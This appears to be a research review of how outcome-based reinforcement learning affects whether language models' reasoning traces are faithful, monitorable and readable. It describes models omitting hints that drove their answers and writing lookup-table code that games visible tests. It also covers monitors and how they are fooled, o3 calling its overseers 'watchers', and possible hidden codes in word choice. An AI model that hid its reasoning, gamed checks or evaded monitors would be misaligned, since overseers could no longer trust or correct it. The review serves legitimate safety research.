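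Training improved the traces themselves. When the untrained 7B model used the trained model's traces, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88. The trained 7B model, however, did nearly as well with the untrained model's traces (0.88) as with its own (0.89). The better traces mattered more at 32B, where the trained model's correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.66 when it used the untrained model's traces.

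Li and colleagues caution that these tests concern only how the finished model uses a trace. Writing traces may still have helped it learn. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports a related decline in other models that take images as input, whose faithfulness generally fell during reinforcement learning aimed at accuracy. Written steps may help little in judging an image, so one would expect models to learn to answer without relying on them.

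### Hints that the trace leaves out

Yanda Chen and colleagues, who ran Anthropic's 2025 hint experiment, also tracked how often a model's traces mentioned hints as outcome-based training progressed. Xiong and colleagues cite this work and OpenAI's as evidence that early training brings an improvement that later levels off or partly reverses.

How often a model mentions a hint depends heavily on the hint's form. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), the mention rate for correct hints was often below 10% when the hint was a bare answer, but above 80% when it was an equation. A model can copy a bare answer in one step, but it has to work out an equation, and the working tends to appear in the trace.

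How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the model. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six kinds of hint and found that the rate varied with the architecture, the training method and the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 such models chose the wrong answer that a hint suggested. Neither the trace nor the answer acknowledged the hint in only 11.8% of them. Someone reading only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases, so the traces were informative, though incomplete.

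Those tests used finished models, so they can't separate the effect of the reward from everything else in a model's history. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) followed models through outcome-only training in three settings.

In the first, Gemma 3 1B was trained on arithmetic prompts that included a Stanford professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. The model's accuracy levelled off near 75%, as it would if the model copied the guess. It followed wrong guesses more and more often, but its traces seldom mentioned them. The researchers also changed the guess in the prompt and, separately, in the trace, then compared the effects on the answer. Over training, the guess in the prompt gained influence relative to the one in the trace, so the model was also relying less on its trace.

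The second setting was code repair, with a reward for passing a set of visible tests. The models learned to write lookup tables that returned the expected outputs. Their code passed almost all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Their traces almost never contained the lookup tables.

In the third, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints at test time. When the model followed a hint, the hint appeared in its trace less and less often as training went on. Training without hints couldn't have rewarded the model for hiding them, so the omission seems to be a side effect of learning to answer in general.

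Jia and colleagues found a remedy that does not change the reward. Their "CoT Gradient" method changes how training updates the network's weights, so that only activations at positions in the trace contribute directly to the update. With this method, about 90% of the traces that followed a hint in the mathematics experiment reflected it in some way, with no loss of accuracy on problems without hints. The model followed wrong hints about as often as before. In code repair it still cheated, but its traces revealed the cheating much more often.

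A trace that doesn't mention a hint may still show the hint's effect. In one example from *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, the question was about an electrical path. After a hint towards a wrong option, the trace began to treat the path as a physical one that had to stay unobstructed, so readers could see the distorted reasoning that led to the answer.

### Monitorability early and late in training

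OpenAI's measure of monitorability, g-mean², counts both kinds of error that a monitor can make. It is the product of two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a monitor reads 100 traces in which the model used a hint and 100 in which it didn't. If it flags 80 of the first group and clears 90 of the second, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores about 0.25.

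Xiong and colleagues used the same measure to track two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1, through 800 steps of training. Both models had already had warm-up training on long traces. The reward depended only on accuracy and format. The table shows the change in g-mean², averaged over the two models, on tests of science, code and general knowledge.

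| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All types together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early column records the best score in the first 300 steps. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the gain, so some of the early rise may not be real. The differences between kinds of data are harder to explain this way. Training Qwen3-4B on science questions lowered its monitorability slightly on science and substantially on code. Instruction-following data, which trains a model to satisfy explicit constraints, helped even after training on everything else. A further 600 steps on such data raised the best score of Qwen3-4B from 0.54 to 0.64 and that of the smaller model from 0.42 to 0.57.

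The researchers credit these gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, not to greater reliance on the trace. Attention is how a transformer draws on earlier tokens. Attention from the answer to the trace tended to be lower when monitorability was higher. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability", in which the model describes the prompt's influence accurately in a trace that its answer doesn't use.

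These are correlations, and a further experiment complicates them. The researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer matched the new conclusion. More monitorable versions of Qwen3-4B also tended to follow the altered trace more closely, but the relationship was less consistent in the smaller model. So greater reliance on the trace may accompany the rise in monitorability in some models, even if it isn't the main cause.

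OpenAI measured monitorability (g-mean²) during the training of two of its frontier models, o3 and GPT-5.1, with a suite of 13 evaluations. Monitorability rose in the first steps and then changed little on average. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at that scale did not materially degrade monitorability, but noted that it had studied only two runs and that larger runs might differ. Its later models have become less monitorable.

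The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, also reports a decline that the average doesn't show. Monitorability fell on some tasks where the models could manage with less reasoning. On difficult science questions with a hint that gave away the answer, the traces grew shorter over training and the monitor caught less. As in the ReasoningGym experiment, training no longer keeps the trace informative once a model can reach the answer without it.

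An apparent decline in scores on another OpenAI test was an artefact of how its questions were selected, as Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. The test gives the model a motive to underperform and checks whether its trace reveals that it did so. For each question, they sample 30 answers with the motive and 30 without, and keep the question if the motive appears to increase wrong answers. If the motive had no effect but the model happened to make 13 mistakes with it and 10 without, the old procedure kept the question and scored the monitor on finding deliberate failure in the traces, though there was none. As real underperformance became rare late in training, such questions came to dominate the score.

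The new procedure uses 60% of the samples to select questions whose effect is clearly larger than chance, and the rest to calculate the score. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified, so OpenAI no longer reports a score for those steps. Guan and colleagues give a corrected curve only for this test. Chance might also explain part of the decline on the science questions, or some of the late losses that Xiong and colleagues found two months before the correction appeared.

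OpenAI also found that monitorability improved when researchers asked the model follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and gave the monitor the new traces. The improvement was greater for models that had reasoned only briefly the first time. The follow-up answers alone helped less, so the additional information was mostly in the traces.

### Why the results differ

The clearest distinction is between problems the model can answer without a trace and problems it can't. Difficulty alone is a poor guide to which kind a problem is. Xiong and colleagues found lower monitorability on harder tests. They also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems of different difficulty. Its average g-mean² was 0.39 after training on problems it initially solved in at least half of its attempts, and 0.21 after training on problems it initially solved less often.

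They suggest that when a problem is too hard for the model even with a trace, the model uses the hint without explaining itself. The model also seldom earned a reward on the hardest training problems, so it learned less from them. A model therefore probably relies most on its trace for problems it can solve with a trace but not without one. The MATH problems in the experiment by Yu and colleagues fit this description, because the model rarely solved them at first but learned to solve more than half by writing longer solutions.

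Model size changes which problems fall in that range, and the effect can go in either direction. In the ReasoningGym experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 ended with low CIR and SR on most tasks. The 7-billion-parameter version more often ended with a high SR, though its CIR stayed near zero on some tasks. Very small models may be too weak to write traces that help them. Among the image models, the 32B model also kept more of its reliance on the trace than the 7B model did, though this compares only two sizes on one unusual task.

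Larger models can also do more of their reasoning in their activations. To study this, OpenAI pretrained a family of models with compute ranging over two orders of magnitude, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. At a given level of capability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. A developer could therefore choose the smaller model and accept a "monitorability tax" of more computation per answer and slightly lower capability. The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle sizes fell well off the trend.

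The traces a model writes at the start also matter. Across the 40 ReasoningGym tasks, the rank correlation between initial and final scores was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. Models rarely developed good traces on tasks where their traces were vague at the start. The reward can only reinforce what the model already samples, so it can't reinforce useful calculations if none of the traces contains one. The warm-up succeeds by adding traces with useful calculations to the samples.

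Finally, the studies disagree partly because they measured different things. *FaithRL* (2026) counts a step as faithful if the evidence supports it, and reports no meaningful improvement in the share of such steps under standard reinforcement learning. It doesn't establish whether the model used those steps. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) measures influence. Researchers inserted hints into the traces of DeepSeek R1 and two Qwen models to steer them away from an item they had included in over 99% of responses. The Qwen models then included it less than 15% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 included it either 26% or 44% of the time, depending on the hint. This is strong evidence that traces affect answers, but it doesn't show that the models needed the traces.

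Two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B, which acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 89% of the time, with a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1, which did so 54% of the time. When they blocked the answer from drawing on the trace, Qwen3-8B's answers changed less than the distilled model's. They take this as a sign that the blocking test is unreliable. That may be true, but a model can also openly report a hint in a trace it barely uses. For the same reason, the steady averages from OpenAI's two training runs show that monitors could still predict the models' behaviour, but don't show how far the answers depended on the traces.

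## What counts as a readable trace, and how far traces have drifted

### Readable to whom

Whether a trace is readable depends on the reader. A number theorist can follow "ord₇(3) = 6", but most people can't. A bilingual person or a language model can read a trace that switches into Chinese, while an auditor who knows only English has to translate it.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that researchers define readability with different readers in mind. Some ask people whether they can interpret a trace. Others use a strong model to estimate whether a person could follow the trace or to look for meaningless text. Still others measure how well a weak model can reject bad answers. A trace can meet one definition but not another. For example, a fluent paragraph that skips the hardest step contains no meaningless text,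 but a weak model may be unable to check it.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift without any reader. They compare the model's output with what people would write:

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

Here π gives the model's probabilities for each possible trace and answer, and P gives the probabilities of the same texts in human language. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single word choice is Σ P(w) · ln(P(w)/π(w)), summed over the possible words w. Suppose that at some point in a trace, people would write "therefore" 90% of the time and "ergo" 10% of the time. A model that writes "therefore" 10% of the time and "ergo" 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.9 · ln 9 − 0.1 · ln 9, or about 1.76. A model that writes "marinade" 98% of the time and "therefore" and "ergo" 1% of the time each has a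 divergence of about 4.28.

Readers would understand "ergo", so drift in this sense is not the same as illegibility. The definition covers answers as well as traces, so a model drifts if it correctly answers questions that people usually get wrong. Nobody can calculate drift for a real model, because P is unknown. Sullivan and Koller use it to prove theorems about training, not to score traces.

In their experiments, the same starting model developed different linguistic habits each time they trained it on the same data. So a second model trained on the same tasks would not necessarily be better at reading the first one's traces.

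### Five kinds of odd text

People call traces unreadable for at least five different reasons, which cause different problems for a monitor.

The mildest drift is dropped grammar. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) quotes a trace that reads "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." A programmer can follow this about as easily as a colleague's notes.

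The essay *The unintelligibility is ours* examines this style in DeepSeek V3.2, using puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The model starts with fairly complete sentences, then leaves out verbs and the spaces after commas. It seems to be imitating the look of human notes rather than inventing a compressed code, even though DeepSeek penalised long traces when it trained V3.2. "Dog" takes one token, but the model's abbreviation "Dg" takes two. One passage of the shorthand takes 92 tokens, and the same passage takes 89 with the full words restored.

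Switching between human languages is also easy to explain from human text. V3.2 sometimes inserts 至少 ("at least") into an English sentence where the meaning fits. It has also written 也不知到 for 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters sound the same, so people who type Chinese by sound easily confuse them, and the model presumably learned the mistake from their text. Sullivan and Koller doubt whether language switching counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too.

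Ordinary words used in private senses are harder to notice. OpenAI's o3 came to use "watchers" for whatever might be monitoring or grading it. Sullivan and Koller give a smaller example from Llama-3.2-1B, which they trained with outcome rewards on school mathematics problems. Its trace referred to the cost of a dog when the problem was about the cost of grooming the dog. A single sentence like this could be a mistake, so a researcher has to find the model using a word the same way repeatedly to show that it has a private sense.

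Nonsense strings have no evident meaning for any human reader. A GPT-5 trace that Sullivan and Koller reproduce contains the line "Ear illusions." between remarks about writing code. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026) reports nonsense in small models distilled from DeepSeek R1 and then trained on mathematics. Several runs ended with high accuracy and nonsense tokens in the traces, especially at high sampling temperatures, which make unlikely tokens more common. The nonsense did not appear to serve a function.

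The last kind is hidden meaning inside ordinary text. Suppose a model writes "Let me double-check" when an intermediate result is even and "Let me verify" when it is odd, and later steps depend on which phrase it used. The wording would carry information that readers would miss because every sentence looks normal.

The other four kinds have all appeared in reasoning models, but Jose thinks a consistent hidden code goes beyond anything these models have shown. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes an attempt to produce something similar by rewarding a 1.5-billion-parameter model for correct mathematics and penalising traces that a monitor judged to be understandable mathematical reasoning. The model sometimes fooled the monitor, but after about 4,000 training steps against a stronger monitor, it had not learned to produce traces that were both illegible and helpful.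 This is weak evidence about much larger models, and a successful code would be hard to find by looking for odd text.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixed languages

DeepSeek-AI reported the first of these cases, R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese, in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to the underlying model's training text, which was in several languages, especially those two. Mixing was particularly common when the training prompts were in several languages.

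For R1, the company added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

When the target language is English, a 400-word trace with 360 English words scores 0.9. DeepSeek-AI added this score directly to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer adds 1, replacing the other 40 words with English ones adds a tenth as much.

The effect can be much larger when all the answers in a group are right, because only the language reward then separates the samples. Suppose eight of 16 correct traces are 98% English and the other eight are entirely English. The average language reward is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.01. Since DeepSeek-AI divides by the standard deviation, the mixed traces get a credit of −1 and the English ones +1. Wrong and right answers would get the same two credits if half of the answers were wrong and there were no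 language reward.

DeepSeek-AI tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. The traces stayed consistent in language throughout training with the reward, but became steadily less consistent without it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably on mathematics and slightly worse on coding. The company accepted the drop in coding performance because people prefer readable traces.

That small loss is the main experimental evidence that mixing languages helps a model, and it comes from one comparison on one small model. The reward is also a narrow measure of legibility. A trace of random English words would get the highest score, while a Chinese phrase that any bilingual reader could follow would lower the score.

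R1's warm-up data included R1-Zero traces that people had filtered and corrected (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*), which is another reason R1's traces are more readable than R1-Zero's. We therefore can't tell from R1 what outcome-based training alone does to traces.

### OpenAI o3's vocabulary

o3's traces are odd in a different way. The model repeats certain English words where they make no sense, as in a line that Jose quotes: "Now lighten disclaim overshadow overshadow intangible." Other words it repeats this way include "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade".

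Participants in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* cite a study of scheming in which one of these odd words, "overshadow", was up to 60,000 times as frequent in traces as in ordinary web text. The odd words were more common on science questions than in the tests of scheming, so they were not a reaction to being tested for misbehaviour.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracks some less conspicuous words through part of o3's training, when OpenAI was rewarding capabilities and had not yet begun any safety training. The researchers compared successive versions of the model in five test scenarios. Early versions rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later versions used them more often, and increasingly to refer to something outside the story of the task, such as a grader or an overseer. The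 model also mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but the model used its name loosely for things connected with deception, evaluation or alignment.

Finding these words took extensive manual review. "Disclaim disclaim" is obviously strange, but "scoreboard" could belong in a sentence about a game. A monitor that searches traces for "grader" would miss "watchers" until someone worked out what that word meant. It would then be useful evidence. But learning the vocabulary has limits. In the LessWrong discussion of the metagaming work, one of the researchers says the traces depend so heavily on the model's own concepts and vocabulary that they are "compatible with many mutually exclusive stories" about why the model acted.

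The shifts in word meaning are also better evidence about outcome-based training than the famous nonsensical repetitions are. One of the o3 researchers said in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* that the long repetitions mostly appeared later, during safety training. OpenAI trained the model directly on example traces at that stage. In the earlier traces, the researcher saw far less repetition but a significant change in what words meant.

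### Jose's survey of 14 models

In October 2025, Jose surveyed 14 models to see how common illegible traces were across developers. The survey used GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the answer choices removed to make it harder. Ten of the models were reasoning models: DeepSeek R1 and R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six Claude models. The other four were DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1.

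Jose divided each trace into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o score each chunk for illegibility. In one example, R1 has to count the possible products of a reaction that starts with a bromobenzene. A chunk that begins "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out" scored 1. A chunk in which the word "benzyne" had turned into "benz Sibelius" scored 5, and one containing "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern" scored 8. Jose considers text that scores above 5 difficult to monitor.

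Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces. The average score was 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1 and 3.78 for QwQ. Model size made little difference. All the models returned to legible text for their answers. R1 and R1-Zero were built from the same base as DeepSeek V3, which almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose concluded that reinforcement learning was the likely cause.

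Traces usually began legibly and became less legible as they went on. They were also less legible on harder questions, possibly because harder questions tend to need longer traces, which have more late text.

The Claude models are an exception. They write readable traces and score high on difficult tasks, which shows that strong performance doesn't require illegible reasoning. But Jose notes that they gained less from writing traces than the other reasoning models did, so Anthropic may have given them less outcome-based training for long reasoning. Participants in the later discussion also point out that Anthropic trained some Claude models directly on their traces and used those models' traces in the warm-up for later ones, which may be why the traces are readable.

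### Whether the unreadable parts do any work

To test whether QwQ used the parts that people couldn't read, Jose then cut each trace at the first chunk with an illegibility score of 6 or more, gave QwQ only the text before the cut, and asked for an immediate answer. The number of incorrect answers rose by 36%.

Jose also describes this as a heavy drop in accuracy. The two descriptions can refer to the same result, because how much accuracy a model loses from a given relative increase in errors depends on its starting accuracy. If a model begins with 40% of its answers right, 36% more errors raises its error rate from 60% to about 82%, so its accuracy falls to about 18%, less than half of what it was. If it begins with 80% right, its accuracy falls only to about 73%.

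In a second experiment, Jose tested whether illegible reasoning works better than legible reasoning by taking 100 samples from QwQ on each question and comparing the legibility of each trace with whether its answer was right. More legible traces did better on some questions and worse on others. The average correlation was 0.061, and a correlation that small accounts for less than 0.4% of the variation in correctness.

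The two results are compatible, because a model might depend on an illegible passage in one trace yet do equally well on another attempt with a legible trace. Jose concluded that the illegible text was useful to QwQ but no more effective than ordinary language.

Readers of Jose's post raised two objections to the truncation test. One reader objected that the cut removes everything after the first bad chunk, including readable reasoning. If a trace contains one stray "marinade" and then solves the problem in plain English, cutting it at "marinade" will lower accuracy even though the word did nothing. The reader suggested having a capable model delete only the nonsensical words.

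Jose replied that models were poor at identifying those words. When Jose asked a Claude model to explain one such passage, it only reported being confused. Jose also repeated the test with 500-character chunks, so that the nonsense would share a chunk with a smaller amount of readable text, and got similar results. This partly answers the objection, but smaller chunks don't help if useful text comes after the cut.

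The other objection was that a model may do badly on a truncated trace just because the input is unfamiliar, a general problem with tests that edit traces. The reader proposed removing the illegible text and training the model on the edited traces, and was 90% confident that accuracy would then fall by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger drop for traces as illegible as o3's, but a smaller one than in the truncation test. Jose wanted to run a similar experiment but never did, so the disagreement is unresolved.

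Jose doubted that cutting a trace mid-sentence caused the drop, because by that point the trace had few well-formed sentences left to interrupt. Letting QwQ keep reasoning after the cut would have made the input less abrupt, but the model often wrote at least as much new reasoning as Jose had removed.

Another researcher gave QwQ complete traces that it had written earlier and sampled several answers from each. More illegible traces led to more correct answers, which would support Jose's view, but the effect disappeared once the researcher controlled for the length of the reasoning. Apparently, longer traces were more helpful and also more likely to contain strange text, but the strange text itself didn't help.

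### A faulty copy of R1

The most serious problem with the survey was how Jose accessed R1. Jose used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies hosting copies of open-weight models like R1. A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist suspected that one of these companies had set R1 up incorrectly. The samples looked to nostalgebraist like "token soup", almost as if the model had picked tokens at random.

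In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeats the R1 experiment with Jose's code, the same 100 questions and three samples per question. The only intended change was switching the host from Targon to Novita.

| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (the repeat) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

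None of the traces from Novita scored above 5. On the questions where Targon's traces had averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. That comparison somewhat favours Novita, because nostalgebraist chose the questions on which Targon had done worst, and some of those results would have improved by chance in any repeat. But chance can't explain why all the highly illegible traces disappeared. Novita's higher accuracy also makes it unlikely that its copy was the damaged one.

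This convinced Jose that faulty hosting had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose still finds the QwQ experiments interesting and thinks, though not confidently, that the Qwen results depend less on the choice of host.

The correction removes much of the evidence that reinforcement learning made R1 illegible, since the argument relied on the contrast between R1 and DeepSeek V3. The repeat did not include R1-Zero, so R1-Zero's original score is now in doubt but has not been replaced. A hosting fault might also explain why traces got worse as they went on, because each additional token gives the fault another chance to appear. Jose's finding that the answers were always legible fits this explanation less well, since, according to nostalgebraist, faulty hosting can garble answers as well as traces.

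### How far to trust the graders

Even with a properly hosted model, the scores depend on the grading model. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, posted in April 2026, describes the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using a language model as the judge. Its author also commented on Jose's post, reporting trouble reproducing the R1 scores and poor agreement between graders. Some graders seemed to give high scores to Chinese words that made sense in context.

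This last problem matters because a grader that treats 至少 as nonsense can mistake a trace that switches languages for one that has broken down. The author considers the scores useful as a first filter, but not precise enough to show whether illegible text is load-bearing.

Jose had received similar feedback that the grader gave inflated illegibility scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. The repeat of the R1 experiment contains clear examples. Only three of the traces from Novita scored as high as 5, and GPT-4o's explanations mentioned complex chemical notation, a convoluted naming process and repetition. A chemist might have read the notation easily. Scores in the middle of the scale therefore reflect difficult subject matter as well as damaged language, but the highest scores in Jose's data clearly went to gibberish.

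### Whether a weaker model can use the trace

Roytburg and colleagues avoid asking a judge for an opinion. They give a weaker model the beginning of a trace and see whether it can finish the problem. Their measure, first-order transfer utility, is the weaker model's average accuracy over many cut points:

transfer utility = average over x of (accuracy after reading the first x% of the trace)

If a weak model solves 20% of problems after reading a quarter of the trace, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 80% after all of it, the trace scores 0.5, the average of the four results. A trace that leaves out important steps scores lower, even if its sentences are easy to read.

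They applied this to 84,396 traces from 12 open-weight models, covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admissions tests. The readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Each reader could add up to 1,024 tokens of its own reasoning before answering. The experiment included only problems that all 12 stronger models had solved. The table shows five of those 12.

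| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |

The overall correlation between accuracy and transfer utility is −0.39, weak enough to allow many exceptions. Roytburg and colleagues emphasise that the most capable and most concise models rank low for transfer utility, and GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, does. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tie for third in accuracy, rank first and third for transfer utility.

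To check whether traces scored well only because they gave the answer away early, the researchers repeated the ranking using only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared. The new rankings agreed closely with the original ones (average correlation 0.84). The two weak readers also ranked the models similarly. Transfer utility somewhat helped predict whether a weak monitor could verify a trace in mathematics or logic, but it helped less when the reasoning depended on facts.

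QwQ and R1 did well on this measure, although Jose's grader had given them high illegibility scores. Part of the difference may come from R1's faulty host and from the easier problems, since Roytburg and colleagues kept only problems that all 12 models solved. The two methods also penalise different faults. QwQ and R1 write long, repetitive traces, which give a weaker model many chances to pick up the argument. GPT-OSS-120B's concise traces can be in good English but still hard to use, because they may skip steps a weaker model needs.

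### Evidence from newer models

The evidence on OpenAI's later models is mixed. GPT-5's traces contain some of the same strange words as o3's. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports limited evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used less non-standard language than GPT-5. But the later GPT-5.3-Codex mixed languages more than its predecessors. According to its system card, which a participant quotes in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in their English sentences, and were more common when the model was stuck in repetitive loops.

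Participants in the same discussion disagree about how widespread illegible traces are. One, who has read traces from many developers' models, considers o3 "uniquely illegible" and finds the other models, including ones more capable than o3, much closer to ordinary English. The o3 researcher replies that readable traces from other companies are weak evidence about outcome-based training, because those companies may have trained the traces directly. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how each company trained its models.

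Odd language has also spread to the text models write for users. Sullivan and Koller describe online tools that translate "Claudish", the characteristic style of Anthropic's models, into plain English. One example turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge". The original is recognisable English, but a reader has to know some jargon and work out that the second half repeats the first.

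Direct evidence about the traces of the strongest models is scarcer because their developers usually publish only summaries. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their study for this reason. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) describes a workaround in which a model writes its reasoning into a custom tool. With this tool, GPT-6 Astra wrote out only the crucial steps and did the elementary ones internally. This text may differ from the model's hidden trace, but if the two are similar, unwritten steps would give a reader of Astra's reasoning more trouble than strange words would.

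## Why outcome reward might favour or resist unreadable reasoning

Training on answers alone is the main suspect for the odd language in reasoning traces. The argument against it has four premises:

1. The reward doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the trace.
2. Some unreadable sequences do the same work as ordinary language at least as well, or with fewer tokens.
3. Training can find those sequences.
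4. Nothing else holds the trace to ordinary language.

If all four premises hold, long enough training should produce traces that nobody can follow. Premise 1 is true almost by definition when only the final answer is rewarded. The evidence for the other three is mixed.

### How much drift the reward allows

Sullivan and Koller prove that outcome-based training can increase drift, as they define it, past any limit without lowering the reward. They imagine a model that always writes the trace people would be least likely to write, then gives the answer most likely to be right. They mix the starting model with this one, reducing the starting model's share from one half to one third, then one quarter, and so on. Every mixture gets at least as much reward as the starting model, while the distance from human language grows without limit.

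Supervised training on example traces limits how far a model can drift from ordinary writing. A model that gives almost no probability to the text of its examples reproduces them very badly, so training that keeps improving the match can't produce such a model. The limit may still be high if the examples are far from ordinary writing.

Sullivan and Koller point out that permitting drift is different from causing it. The imagined model also answers correctly whatever its trace contains, so its trace doesn't affect the answer. A model that needs its trace has less freedom to change its wording, because a change that breaks a later step also makes the answer wrong.

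### Whether unreadable text works as well

Another theorem seems to support premise 2. Sullivan and Koller prove that, for any cap on drift, some model beyond the cap earns a higher reward than every model within it. They conclude that developers can't keep traces monitorable at the frontier without losing performance.

That conclusion goes further than the theorem, because the definition of drift covers answers as well as traces. Suppose people get a question wrong 10% of the time and a model gets it wrong with probability ε. The wrong answers contribute 0.1 · ln(0.1/ε) to the model's drift. This is 0.46 when ε is one in a thousand and 1.15 when it is one in a million, and it grows without limit as ε approaches zero. So a model that never made a mistake would have infinite drift, even if it wrote its traces in plain English.

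Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all the drift in the theorem can come from the answers. They reply that on tasks where people usually fail, people's traces lead to wrong answers, so a model that kept those traces and answered correctly would have changed what the traces mean. But people occasionally write sound arguments on these tasks, and the model could write such arguments much more often, in a form that a person could still read. The theorem also doesn't show how much reward a model loses under a given cap, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested it experimentally.

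There is little direct evidence that keeping traces readable reduces performance. DeepSeek-AI saw a small drop in coding performance when it rewarded traces for staying in one language. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a different result from another small model. In that model, rewarding accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero, and adding a consistency term to the reward restored it with no loss of accuracy.

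Saving tokens matters only if training penalises length. *CWM* (2025), which describes a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta, reports one such penalty. At the start of training, the reward for a correct answer fell linearly from 1 at 8,000 tokens to −1, the reward for a wrong answer, at 64,000. Meta raised the 8,000-token threshold until the penalty disappeared after 10,000 steps. Strictly speaking, a length penalty is pressure on the trace, but it is common in training that otherwise rewards only answers. It would favour a compact code if a model found one.

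There is little sign that models have found one. The abbreviations in DeepSeek V3.2's traces don't save tokens. *Some evidence against the idea strange CoT stems from incentives to compress language* describes a quick test based on entropy, which measures how varied a text's tokens are:

H = −Σ p(w) · log₂ p(w)

Here p(w) is the share of the text made up of token w. A text that uses two tokens equally often has an entropy of 1 bit per token, and one that uses four equally often has 2 bits. If a model packed more information into each token, the entropy of its traces should rise. But traces from a version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning had about 0.7 bits less entropy per token than traces from a version tuned only to follow instructions.

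The author considers this weak evidence. Text written for users contains much decorative variety, and training might remove that first and compress the reasoning only later. Entropy would then fall before rising, and testing for that requires many checkpoints from a single training run.

A model could also hide a code in text that looks normal. A commenter on 1a3orn (2025), *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, notes that choosing among eight near-synonyms, such as a "firm", "robust" or "sound" plan, could carry three bits of information. 1a3orn replies that these words already differ in meaning, so a model has little reason to give them a second, coded meaning. Word choice can clearly carry a code, but nobody has shown that using one would help a model solve problems.

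### Finding a code by trial

A private code is hard to discover because training can only reinforce what the model happens to write. If "marinade" stood for the number 48, writing it would help only if later steps treated it as 48, and training can't reinforce that reading until the model has started writing the word. If a solution needed ten such words, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in the right place, all ten would appear about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

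Gradual change is easier because a word can shift slightly in meaning while the text around it still works, and later training can build on the shift. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, one participant argues that human languages change this way too, without anyone setting out to invent a new one. The new usage doesn't have to be more efficient for this to happen.

*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* rewarded a small model for unreadable but correct mathematics, which gave it a direct incentive to develop a code. The model got past the initial grader by putting a block of gibberish beside an ordinary solution. The researcher then used a stronger grader that rated only the lines most like mathematics.

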